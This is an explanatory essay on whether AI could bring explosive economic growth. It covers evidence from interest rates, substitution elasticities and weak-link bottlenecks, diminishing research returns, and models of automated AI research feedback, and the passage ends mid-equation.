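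Other influences on interest rates could easily hide a difference of 0.3 points or produce one of the same size. In late 2026 American inflation was high and investors expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise its rate in December. Econbrowser's *Whither Real Rates?* points to government deficits and a loss of confidence in economic policy. AI may be raising rates too, but through present spending. Investment banks and industry groups cited by a Reuters columnist expect large investment in AI, along with higher productivity, to keep real rates up. In Hanson's terms, that is mostly a rise in demand for capital, which would occur even if AI brought only moderate growth. In *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, Klein (2026) judged in August that real rates were still lower than a lasting productivity boom like that of the 1990s would justify.

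To isolate the effect of AI, Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how bond yields moved around 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines came mainly around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. If the Ramsey rule fully explained the declines, good news about AI would be making investors expect slower growth or a lower risk of catastrophe.

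Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, used a different method and found a change in the same direction. They studied the natural rate, the short-term real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, which had risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Its changes in the three days around each of 26 AI release dates added up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and they called the rest a puzzle. Their method would miss anything investors learned about AI between releases, and neither study covers the rise in yields during 2026.

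Government bond yields can fall even when investors expect faster growth. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* explains that faster growth raises tax revenue by more than it raises government spending. Good news about AI could therefore make government bonds safer, so investors would accept lower interest on them.

The effect of AI on interest rates also depends on who receives the gains. Andrews and Farboodi describe a 2026 model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI enriches people who own risky assets, while the households whose saving sets the yield on safe bonds expect to consume less. Those households save more, which lowers yields even though the economy as a whole is expected to grow faster. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), by contrast, models an economy in which each household's share of the income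 from AI depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to accumulate wealth, which raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without that competition.

The form growth takes could also weaken the test. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not a single thing. Chow and his colleagues accept a related exception, in which growth brings new goods that people badly want, such as a treatment that slows ageing. An extra dollar could then be worth as much to people when they are rich as it is now. That would give them good reason to save for the boom, and the prospect of explosive growth might not raise interest rates.

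## Inputs that cannot be multiplied

Saving can pay for more machines, but not for more land or more hours in the day. If production also needs an input that nobody can multiply, additional machines may add little to output. How much they add depends on how easily producers can replace the scarce input with a plentiful one. Economists measure that ease with the elasticity of substitution, and much of the dispute over explosive growth is about its value.

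### The elasticity of substitution

Suppose an economy makes everything from computing, X, and labour, Z:

output = 1/(0.3/X + 0.7/Z).

With one unit each of computing and labour, output is 1. If labour stays at 1 while computing grows, the term 0.3/X shrinks towards zero but the other term stays at 0.7. Output therefore approaches 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so no amount of extra computing can raise it by more than 43%.

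The equation is one case of a general formula,

output = [0.3·X^ρ + 0.7·Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. The example has a σ of 0.5. When σ is 2, the formula becomes (0.3√X + 0.7√Z)², which has no ceiling. When σ is exactly 1, it becomes X^0.3·Z^0.7, which has no ceiling either, but each tenfold increase in computing only doubles output.

| Computing, with labour fixed at 1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
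|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.37 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 4.0 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 1.17 | 1.43 | 16 | about 940 |
| Unlimited | 1.17 | 1.43 | unlimited | unlimited |

The elasticity also describes how producers react to prices. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, they use about σ% more of it per worker. When σ is below 1, use rises by less than the price falls, so computing's share of total spending shrinks as it gets cheaper; when σ is above 1, its share grows. Spending records can therefore help show whether σ is above or below 1.

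### Nordhaus's model and tests

Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) applies this distinction to information technology. In its model, output depends on labour and on capital that improves at a constant rate h. If σ is below 1, capital's share of income falls towards zero and growth per person eventually stops. If σ is above 1, capital's share approaches 100%, and output becomes proportional to the amount of capital multiplied by its quality. The economy then reinvests part of that output in more capital, so the growth rate rises in proportion to e^(ht).

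This is double exponential growth, so output never becomes infinite. Technology doesn't need to accelerate, since capital improves at the same rate throughout. Nordhaus ran an example with a constant number of workers, capital that improves by 10% a year and a σ of 1.25. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. In year 80, wages were rising by 200% a year, although workers by then received a tiny share of income.

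Nordhaus defined the singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year. He listed six signs that should precede it and looked for them in American data. One involved total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all measured inputs combined.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Data | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Earlier studies and recent data | Ambiguous: close to 1 | None |
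| Productivity growth speeds up | Total factor productivity, 1890–2014 | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | None |
| Capital's share of income rises | Income other than pay, 1948–2015 | Positive: up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Private capital since 1960 | Negative: the ratio fell slowly | None |
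| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Private assets, 1960–2012 | Positive, although the share of computers had recently fallen | More than a century away |
| Unmeasured gains from information technology raise productivity elsewhere | Other industries, to 2014 | Negative | None |

The date of 2100 comes from the simulation, in which growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. At 0.47 points a year, the American share would take about 85 years to rise from 40% to 80%. (His summary table gives a rounder 100 years.)

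The list changed between versions. Nordhaus (2021) published the paper in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. In its introduction, reproduced in Climateer Investing's *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), he calls his conclusion tentative and offers the tests as an early warning. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the published paper, lists two signs that are not in the table above. They are much cheaper capital goods, whose prices were falling slowly outside computing, and faster wage growth, which was instead slowing. Futurism counts seven signs in the paper, two of them present. The accounts agree that most of the signs were missing and that the singularity was not near.

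These tests are better at detecting a boom that has begun than at ruling out a later one. The 2017 data end before companies had AI systems that could write software or hold a conversation. The elasticity of about 1 describes machines that needed people to operate them, and a machine that could do a worker's whole job might have a much higher one. Nordhaus's extrapolations would then be too slow. The tests do count against the claim that the long rise of computing had already put the economy on an explosive path.

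### Sectors that stay slow

Economic growth can also slow because the industries with the fastest productivity growth come to account for a smaller share of spending as their goods get cheaper. The economist William Baumol drew attention to this effect, now called the cost disease, in the 1960s. Suppose that people spend half their income on manufactured goods, where productivity grows by 10% a year, and half on personal care, where it grows by 1%. Average growth is 5.5%. If goods become so cheap that people spend only a tenth of their income on them, average growth falls to 1.9%, even though manufacturing productivity still grows by 10% a year.

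Aghion, Jones and Jones built this effect into a model of automation. In the model, production requires many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. Machines do some tasks and people do the rest. When machines take over another task, its workers move to the remaining tasks, so more labour goes into each.

Growth need not accelerate as machines do a steadily larger share of the work, even when automation is nearly complete. If machines take over a fixed fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, labour productivity grows by x/(1 − σ) a year. At x = 1.7% and σ = 0.3, that is 2.4%, whether people still do half of the tasks or only a hundredth. However, Aghion, Jones and Jones found that explosive growth was possible if AI took over every task in both production and research.

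### Weak links in numbers

Charles Jones has since developed the argument with Christopher Tonetti in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They call the essential tasks "weak links", because even infinite output from some of them cannot make up for a shortage of another. They set σ at 0.3, partly because most studies find an elasticity between capital and labour below 1. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because the usual estimates include the effect of moving tasks from people to machines.

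They also looked at the share of American private-sector income that went to computers, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, although computing power kept getting cheaper. Jones (2025) had presented a similar chart as evidence of bottlenecks. The fall since 2000 suggests an elasticity below 1 for ordinary computers. Nordhaus's estimates fit this pattern, with an elasticity above 1 for information capital in general but possibly below 1 for equipment since 2000. This evidence is weaker for AI, because ordinary computers did not replace people in most jobs.

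If machines suddenly did some tasks infinitely well, output would be multiplied by

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ)),

where s is the share of income that those tasks earn today. Software earns about 2%, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1% at σ = 0.3 and by 2% at σ = 0.5. Cognitive work that anyone could do from a computer earns perhaps a third of income. Infinite productivity in all of it would raise output by 19% at σ = 0.3, by 50% at σ = 0.5, and by about 240% at σ = 0.75.

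The 19% figure underestimates the eventual gain in output because it leaves the replaced workers idle. Suppose instead that they move into manual jobs and do them equally well, and that manual work and capital each earn a third of income. Manual labour then doubles, and the result is a one-time rise in output of about 48%.

To predict growth over time, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast machines had taken over tasks in the past. They had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines began doing them. By this measure, machines did about a third of private-sector tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Without new automation after 1950, the United States would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. In their account, rapid improvement in machines matters mainly because people keep finding new tasks for them to do.

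The result depends heavily on the chatbot's estimates. With the baseline numbers, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at the same kind of work. If automation was only half as fast as estimated, that lower limit falls to 0.1 points. An earlier abstract of the paper, posted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), gave a similar gap of five points or more. Jones and Tonetti still label their figures preliminary.

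They then simulated two futures. If AI continues past patterns of automation, American growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task.

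The best-known weak-link model contains a finite-time singularity. Weak links delay it, but only a permanent weak link prevents it. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at those tasks.

The slower future is also close to the borderline between growth that eventually explodes and growth that doesn't. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth eventually explodes if the feedback from output to better machines is strong enough. By Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, the feedback is just too weak if machines automate 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, and just strong enough at 1.8%. No one can estimate past automation that precisely. The error would make little difference for the next 75 years, however, because Jones and Tonetti's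 three versions of this future are almost identical over that period.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) accepts that automating intelligence could well speed up growth but argues that weak links delay most of the gain. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) states the shorter-term conclusion in its title. That forecast is about timing and depends mainly on how quickly machines can take over the remaining tasks.

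### When machines can do every task

Nordhaus uses the example of airline pilots to explain why complete automation differs from earlier labour-saving inventions. Reducing an airliner's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but removing the last pilot makes it infinite. People can limit output only while at least one essential task needs them. Once no task does, the economy can build more of everything that does the work.

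In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, Bayesian Investor accepts that low elasticities limit growth while people do the weakest tasks, but expects general-purpose robots to match typical workers around the end of this decade. The paper's forecast is growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest case of an earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti.

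The prediction makes a large extrapolation from cognitive to physical work. Bayesian Investor notes that AI systems have been completing longer and longer computer tasks, expects the same pattern in robotics, and considers ordinary hardware engineering the main obstacle there now. But progress on software tasks is limited evidence about how soon factories could make enough robots to rewire old buildings or care for confused patients at night.

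New kinds of work could also keep people essential. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model an economy in which machines take over old tasks while innovation creates new ones that people do better. Nordhaus objects that machines more intelligent than people could automate tasks faster than innovation creates them. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks, so their simulations leave out the creation of new ones.

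In their review *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined what standard growth models predict if AI can replace labour. In one model, output is A·K^β, where A is technology, K is the stock of machines and β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1%. Scarce land or minerals would make β less than 1. Using an estimate that productivity eventually rises by about 0.32% for each 1% increase in research, they found that growth is hyperbolic if β exceeds 0.68. Fixed inputs could then account for almost a third of production without preventing a singularity.

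This is a strong reply to the claim that any fixed input stops growth from accelerating. But the equation assumes a constant β, which implies an elasticity of substitution of 1 between machines and fixed inputs. If the elasticity is below 1, β shrinks as machines become plentiful, and fixed inputs eventually limit output.

In a second model, Erdil and Besiroglu removed technological progress and let the economy build AI workers as well as ordinary capital. With a saving rate of 20%, output grows by more than 30% a year if an AI system that replaces one worker costs less than about $15,000. This growth is exponential, not hyper-exponential. They estimated a cost close to that threshold from computer prices and a guess that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, but they left out the cost of the robot body that manual work would need.

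Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Davidson had put the chance of explosive growth at 30%, assuming sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Both figures are judgements, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn against confidence in theirs because it requires economic models to work far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

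### How far output could rise before an input runs short

Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who point to fixed inputs seldom say how much growth those inputs would allow. The weak-link formula gives an estimate. If an input stays fixed while everything else becomes unlimited, output can rise to (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)) times its present level, where f is the fixed input's share of income today.

| Fixed input's share of income | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
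|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (American labour since 1950) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.6 times |
| 20% | 2.0 times | 5 times | 125 times |
| 5% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |
| 1% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

For an input that earns 5% of income, growth of 30% a year would reach the ceiling after about 5 years if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3, 11 years if it is 0.5 and 34 years if it is 0.75. A small bottleneck could therefore end a boom within a few years or allow it to last for decades, depending on an elasticity that nobody has measured at such extremes. The ceiling also rises if people learn to use the scarce input better.

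**Land.** People have often found ways to produce more from the same amount of land. World population has almost tripled since 1960, and farmers have fed it by growing more food per hectare. Factories and data centres can also be built taller or on poor soil. In Kremer's model, growth accelerates even though the amount of land is fixed. Land would seriously limit growth only if technology stopped raising output per hectare, or if people wanted much more of something technology cannot create, such as beachfront property.

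**Energy.** Nordhaus thought efficiency could overcome limits on energy. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, used about ten trillion times as much energy per calculation as a modern desktop. But computing is an unusually favourable example. Melting metal and moving heavy goods already use much closer to the minimum energy they need, so an economy that made more physical goods would need far more power stations.

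The total supply of energy is still large. Even at 30% growth a year, energy use would take about 35 years to reach the limit set by the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The more immediate problem is how quickly power stations and the grid can be built, since a delay of a few years would matter in such a short boom. Erdil and Besiroglu count land, energy and capital among the inputs that may be hard to expand quickly. Limits on energy therefore look more likely to slow explosive growth than to prevent it.

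**Regulation.** A law can make people a weak link even when machines could do the work, for example by requiring a doctor to approve every prescription. A single vote can remove this limit, unlike a shortage of land. The limit can also vary between countries. If a country with 1% of world output grew at 30% a year while the others grew at 3%, it would match their combined output after about twenty years. It would need enough energy, materials and trading partners to do so, and other governments might restrict these.

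Erdil and Besiroglu consider regulation one of the more serious objections, since governments could limit both the development and use of AI. They doubt that such limits would last worldwide, because countries would have strong reasons to abandon them and the cost of training AI keeps falling. But a delay of some years requires much less agreement than a permanent ban.

**Human service.** People may want some services only from other people. Jones suggests that they could continue to value human artists, musicians and athletes. Even a machine that performs perfectly does not satisfy someone who wants to watch a person perform, so better technology cannot remove this bottleneck. How much it slows growth depends on whether people spend a rising share of their income on such services.

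Suppose people spend half their income on human services, whose output stays constant, and half on machine-made goods, whose output grows by 30% a year. Measured growth starts at 15%. If people's elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, goods account for only 7% of spending after ten years, and measured growth has fallen to 2%.

Past changes in spending have been much milder. Nordhaus compared prices and spending for 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012. People tended to spend slightly less of their income on things that became cheaper, which slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. His data cannot show how people would spend if machine-made goods became almost free.

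Of the four, human service is the most plausible permanent limit on measured growth, but it limits machine output much less. In the example, machine-made output is almost fourteen times as large after ten years, even though the growth statistics look normal again. Bayesian Investor makes the related point that people might remain essential in professional sport and dementia care without slowing the expansion of industry, because factories need neither.

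## Diminishing returns to research

Even if machines did every task, an economy would grow only exponentially unless the machines kept improving. Improving them takes research, and research has become steadily less productive in most fields where economists have measured its productivity. Thorstad and other critics consider this one of the main reasons to doubt that growth could keep accelerating.

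### How fast ideas have become harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity in various technologies by dividing each technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers once raised crop yields by 2% a year and the same growth now takes 400, research productivity has fallen by three-quarters.

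Their best-known example is Moore's law. The density of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The table adds figures from the 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues and from a summary by the business school Chicago Booth.

| Case | Increase in researchers | Yearly fall in research productivity |
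|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, since the early 1970s | more than 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Corn and soybean yields | almost 24-fold | about 5% |
| Cotton and wheat yields | 6- to 10-fold | about 5% |
| Health, since 1950 | almost 16-fold | about 5% |
| Whole American economy, since the 1930s | 23-fold | 5.1% |

They also looked at individual companies, where the data are poorer. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of them, by around 10% a year on average.

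Research productivity in the whole economy fell by a factor of 41 (last row of the table), almost entirely because the number of researchers rose while growth did not. Growth in the whole economy includes new products, so this row is a check on the idea that each product runs out of possible improvements while the economy keeps inventing new ones. The figures are rough because "researchers" here means research spending divided by the pay of highly educated workers, and because economic growth has other causes besides research.

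Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". Chips are more than 30 million times as dense as they were in the early 1970s, and the next doubling will add as much density as all the earlier ones together, so it is not surprising that it takes more people. Exponential growth is still the right standard for the debate about singularities, because hyper-exponential growth has to outpace it. But the objection exposes a weakness in the yearly figures, which depend on how far a technology has advanced as well as on how hard each advance was.

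Chips have the fastest yearly decline in research productivity in the table mainly because they improved so quickly. Each time chip density doubled, research productivity fell by only about 13%. Productivity in the American economy grew by about 1.6% a year, so it took more than forty years to double, and economy-wide research productivity fell by almost 90% in that time.

### Jones's equation

In 1995 Charles Jones put diminishing returns into a growth model with the equation

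A′ = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, A′ is its increase per year, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the speed of progress. The exponent β is above zero and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

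A′/A = δ·L^λ/A^β.

If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of technology divides the growth rate by 2^β. Kremer's model sets λ to 1 and β to 0, so ideas never get harder to find.

If the number of researchers is fixed and growth starts at the rate g, the solution is

(A/A₀)^β = 1 + β·g·t.

This is the formula for hyperbolic growth with the sign of the exponent reversed. The growth rate after t years is g/(1 + βgt). With β = 2 and initial growth of 2%, growth falls to 1% after 25 years and 0.5% after 75. Technology improves 2.2-fold over a century, compared with 7.4-fold at a steady 2%.

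Steady growth therefore requires more and more researchers. The growth rate stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows at the rate n, this means that λ·n = β·g, or

g = λ·n/β.

With λ = 1, β = 2 and 4% more researchers each year, technology grows by 2% a year. If it grew faster for a while, the rising difficulty of finding ideas would outpace the increase in researchers, and growth would fall back to 2%. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because research inside the model produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, which is set outside the model.

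Without AI, this implies that growth will slow. Countries can train a larger share of their people as researchers for some time, but that share cannot exceed 100%, and population growth is already slowing.

### What changes when AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. As Ord explains, the amount of research labour is then

L = C·A,

where C is the computing power available to run AI researchers and A is the work they do per unit of computing power. Better software lets the same computers do more research. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

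A′ = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β).

With C fixed, this is the power law with B = λ − β. If λ is greater than β, growth is hyperbolic, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows. Critics and forecasters can therefore accept the same theory and disagree only about the values of λ and β.

In the table, AI takes over research when efficiency is tripling every year, and the takeover does not change the initial speed. Duplication is the same in both cases (λ = 0.6).

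| Years after AI takes over | β = 0.8: growth slows | Steady tripling | β = 0.4: growth is hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 3 times | 3.5 times |
| 2 | 6.2 times | 9 times | 18 times |
| 3 | 13 times | 27 times | about 220 times |
| 4 | 23 times | 81 times | about 38,000 times |
| 5 | 41 times | 243 times | infinite since year 4.6 |

The two numbers are usually combined into the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research. When research effort rises by 1%, technology eventually rises by r%, and the condition for a singularity is r > 1. The ratio determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how soon the singularity arrives. Halving both numbers in the right-hand column leaves r at 1.5 but delays the singularity from 4.6 years to 9.1.

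Bloom's figures imply an r of about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the American economy as a whole, which matches the 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu used. The chip figure is surprising because critics often cite Moore's law as evidence of diminishing returns. Moravec's equation for computer speed, V′ = V², assumes no diminishing returns. With the diminishing returns measured for chips, it becomes roughly V′ = V^1.8, which still reaches infinity in a finite time. A critic of Moravec would do better to question whether machines could do all the chip research, or how quickly anyone could build the factories.

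An r below 1 does not guarantee slow progress either. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI systems are as good as experts and cost about as much to run as today's, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. With a thousand times as many researchers and λ = 0.6, progress would start 63 times faster. In the slowing case, efficiency would then rise about 700,000-fold in the first year if progress depended only on research labour. Other constraints, such as the months it takes to train a model, would surely limit progress first.

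Ord notes that A in these models measures how efficiently an AI does research, not how intelligent it is. He calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Estimates of research returns in software

No one can observe λ and β directly, but r is easier to estimate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the fact that in steady growth r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. For AI software, technology means algorithmic efficiency, which triples when a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the computing power.

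They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is 1, exactly on the borderline. They also list other estimates of efficiency growth. The table shows what r would be under each, if research effort still tripled every year.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Growth in efficiency per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| First stage of training, leading models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
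| First stage of training, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, a 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

Chan and colleagues prefer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They say that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial.

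Research effort is also hard to measure, because companies do not publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. Effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold. If so, the same progress implies a lower r.

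It is also unclear whether r would stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If that code already uses half the chip's capacity, further work can at most double its speed. AI may be especially good at improvements of this kind because it can test them quickly, in which case progress would come in a short spurt. Estimates of r from past human research would miss such a change.

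### Feedback between industries

Improving software is only one way for AI to speed up its own development. AI could also design better chips, and the money it earns could pay for more of them. Economists need to add these effects together, because they might sustain acceleration jointly even if each is too weak to do so alone.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one sector helps the others. As a simplified example with two sectors, suppose that a 1% improvement in either software or chips raises that sector's own yearly gain by 0.8% and the other's by 0.3%. On its own, growth in each sector would slow, because 0.8 is less than 1. If the two improve together, however, a 1% improvement in both raises each yearly gain by 1.1%. This gives the power law with B = 0.1, and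 so a singularity.

For larger networks, the effects form a matrix, and growth explodes if its dominant eigenvalue is above 1. In the example, the eigenvalue is 1.1, but only because chips and software each help the other. If software had no effect on chips, the eigenvalue would fall back to 0.8, however much chips helped software.

Higher output creates another feedback loop by paying for more research. In one simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years.

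The simulation behind the 5% figure starts from full automation of software research, which is the hard part. It also depends on the returns to software research, and nobody knows whether these are above or below 1. Davidson and colleagues find that tasks left to people do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues accept this result but note that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would matter. The chip loop also has a long generation time because factories take years to build. The six-year figure is better read as a sign that the loops could be strong together than as a prediction of timing.

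Trammell and Korinek find that automating research would speed up the change that fully automated production brings, but might not cause that change alone. Forecasters at the research organisation Forethought think the software loop has about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for the production of more chips. The higher odds for hardware fit the high returns in Bloom's chip data.

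### Whether the present feedback is strong enough

AI already does part of the research, so acceleration may have begun to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues test whether the product of three numbers is above 1, the level at which it would: the returns to research, the effect of AI ability on research effort, and the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI ability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures ability by combining results from many tests into one score. If r is 1 and the score rises with computing power as it has in the past, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

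The actual increase seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In a more recent survey, engineers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

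Even 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and engineers' work is only one input to research. A survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point.

The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests. If r were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the gain Anthropic's engineers reported would be just enough. If r were 1.2, the threshold would be about 13%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year of progress, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is too weak at present but appears to be getting stronger. That seems fair for the present, but the same numbers cannot rule out a change within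 a few model releases.

Their calculation treats AI ability as a single quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to a related simplification in Jones's equation, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than a leading researcher. He instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power.

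The supply of AI labour and the share of research tasks it can do both have to grow quickly. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, if AI can do only half the tasks, even an unlimited supply of AI labour raises research output only about sixfold. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370-fold. Greater capability alone does not help for long, because a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more tasks. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and acceleration sustains itself only if both are above 1. It does not require AI to ever do every task.

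Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22, based on the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. His estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. He then ran simulations with values drawn from these uncertain estimates, and growth exploded in 49% of them. It exploded in none of the simulations where efficiency progress was in its slowest fifth and in 85% of those where it was in its fastest fifth.

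The 49% reflects almost complete uncertainty, but the simulations do show what to measure. Better data on efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than better data on everything else in the model combined. The simulations don't account for the computing power that researchers need for their experiments, which could also be an obstacle.

### Experiments that need computing power

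AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments and other development work used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while the final training of its products used 10%. Millions of automated researchers might produce far more ideas than the available computers could test.

A small change to Jones's equation shows how much this could matter. Suppose research effort depends on both labour and experiments, and that experiments account for a share f of research spending:

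research effort = (C·A)^(1−f)·E^f,

where E is the computing power for experiments. If E is fixed, only the first part grows as software improves. The exponent on A becomes 1 + λ(1−f) − β, and a singularity requires

r > 1/(1−f).

If experiments account for half of spending, r must exceed 2, which is more than almost all the estimates above. If they account for a third, r must exceed 1.5.

This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and experiments. If the elasticity is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually stops the acceleration, whatever the value of r. At an elasticity of 0.5, with half of spending on experiments, even unlimited researchers could only double research effort. Above 1, the condition returns to r > 1.

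Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their first model indicates that labour can replace computing power fairly easily. Their second, which accounts for the growing size of the leading AI models, indicates the opposite.

The two models define an experiment differently. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, ten times the computing power allows ten times as many experiments. But if useful experiments must be a fixed fraction of the size of the leading models, and those models have also become ten times larger, the number of experiments stays the same.

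Results from small models do not always hold for large ones, but Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small tests, and that more research might improve their methods for doing so. A large AI workforce could also choose its experiments more carefully or stop unpromising ones early.

A related problem is that better algorithms may work only on larger computers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been much faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme formula:

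ability = min(A, T)·T,

where T is the computing power used for training. If A and T are both 100, ability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises too. In a world like this, past software progress depended on growing computers, and estimates of r that credit it all to research would be too high.

But the past bias towards large models may reflect what researchers were looking for. They expected to have bigger computers every year, so they had little reason to search for methods that suited a fixed amount of computing power. If the supply stopped growing, they might find such methods. The world's AI computing capacity is currently doubling about every seven months, so computing power would be strictly limited only if AI progress ran far ahead of chip production or if investment in chips slowed.

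AI companies could do much to settle the matter. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and comparing their progress, though they admit this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

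## The alternative: growth that is linear in the logarithm

Returns to research could diminish so fast that every tenfold increase in effort adds only the same fixed amount to the result. This is one thing that growth "linear in the logarithm" can mean. The same words also describe ordinary exponential growth, because the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity rises in a straight line over time. If Y is output, t is time, S is a result such as a test score and R is the amount of some input, the two models are

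log Y = a + g·t and S = a + b·log R,

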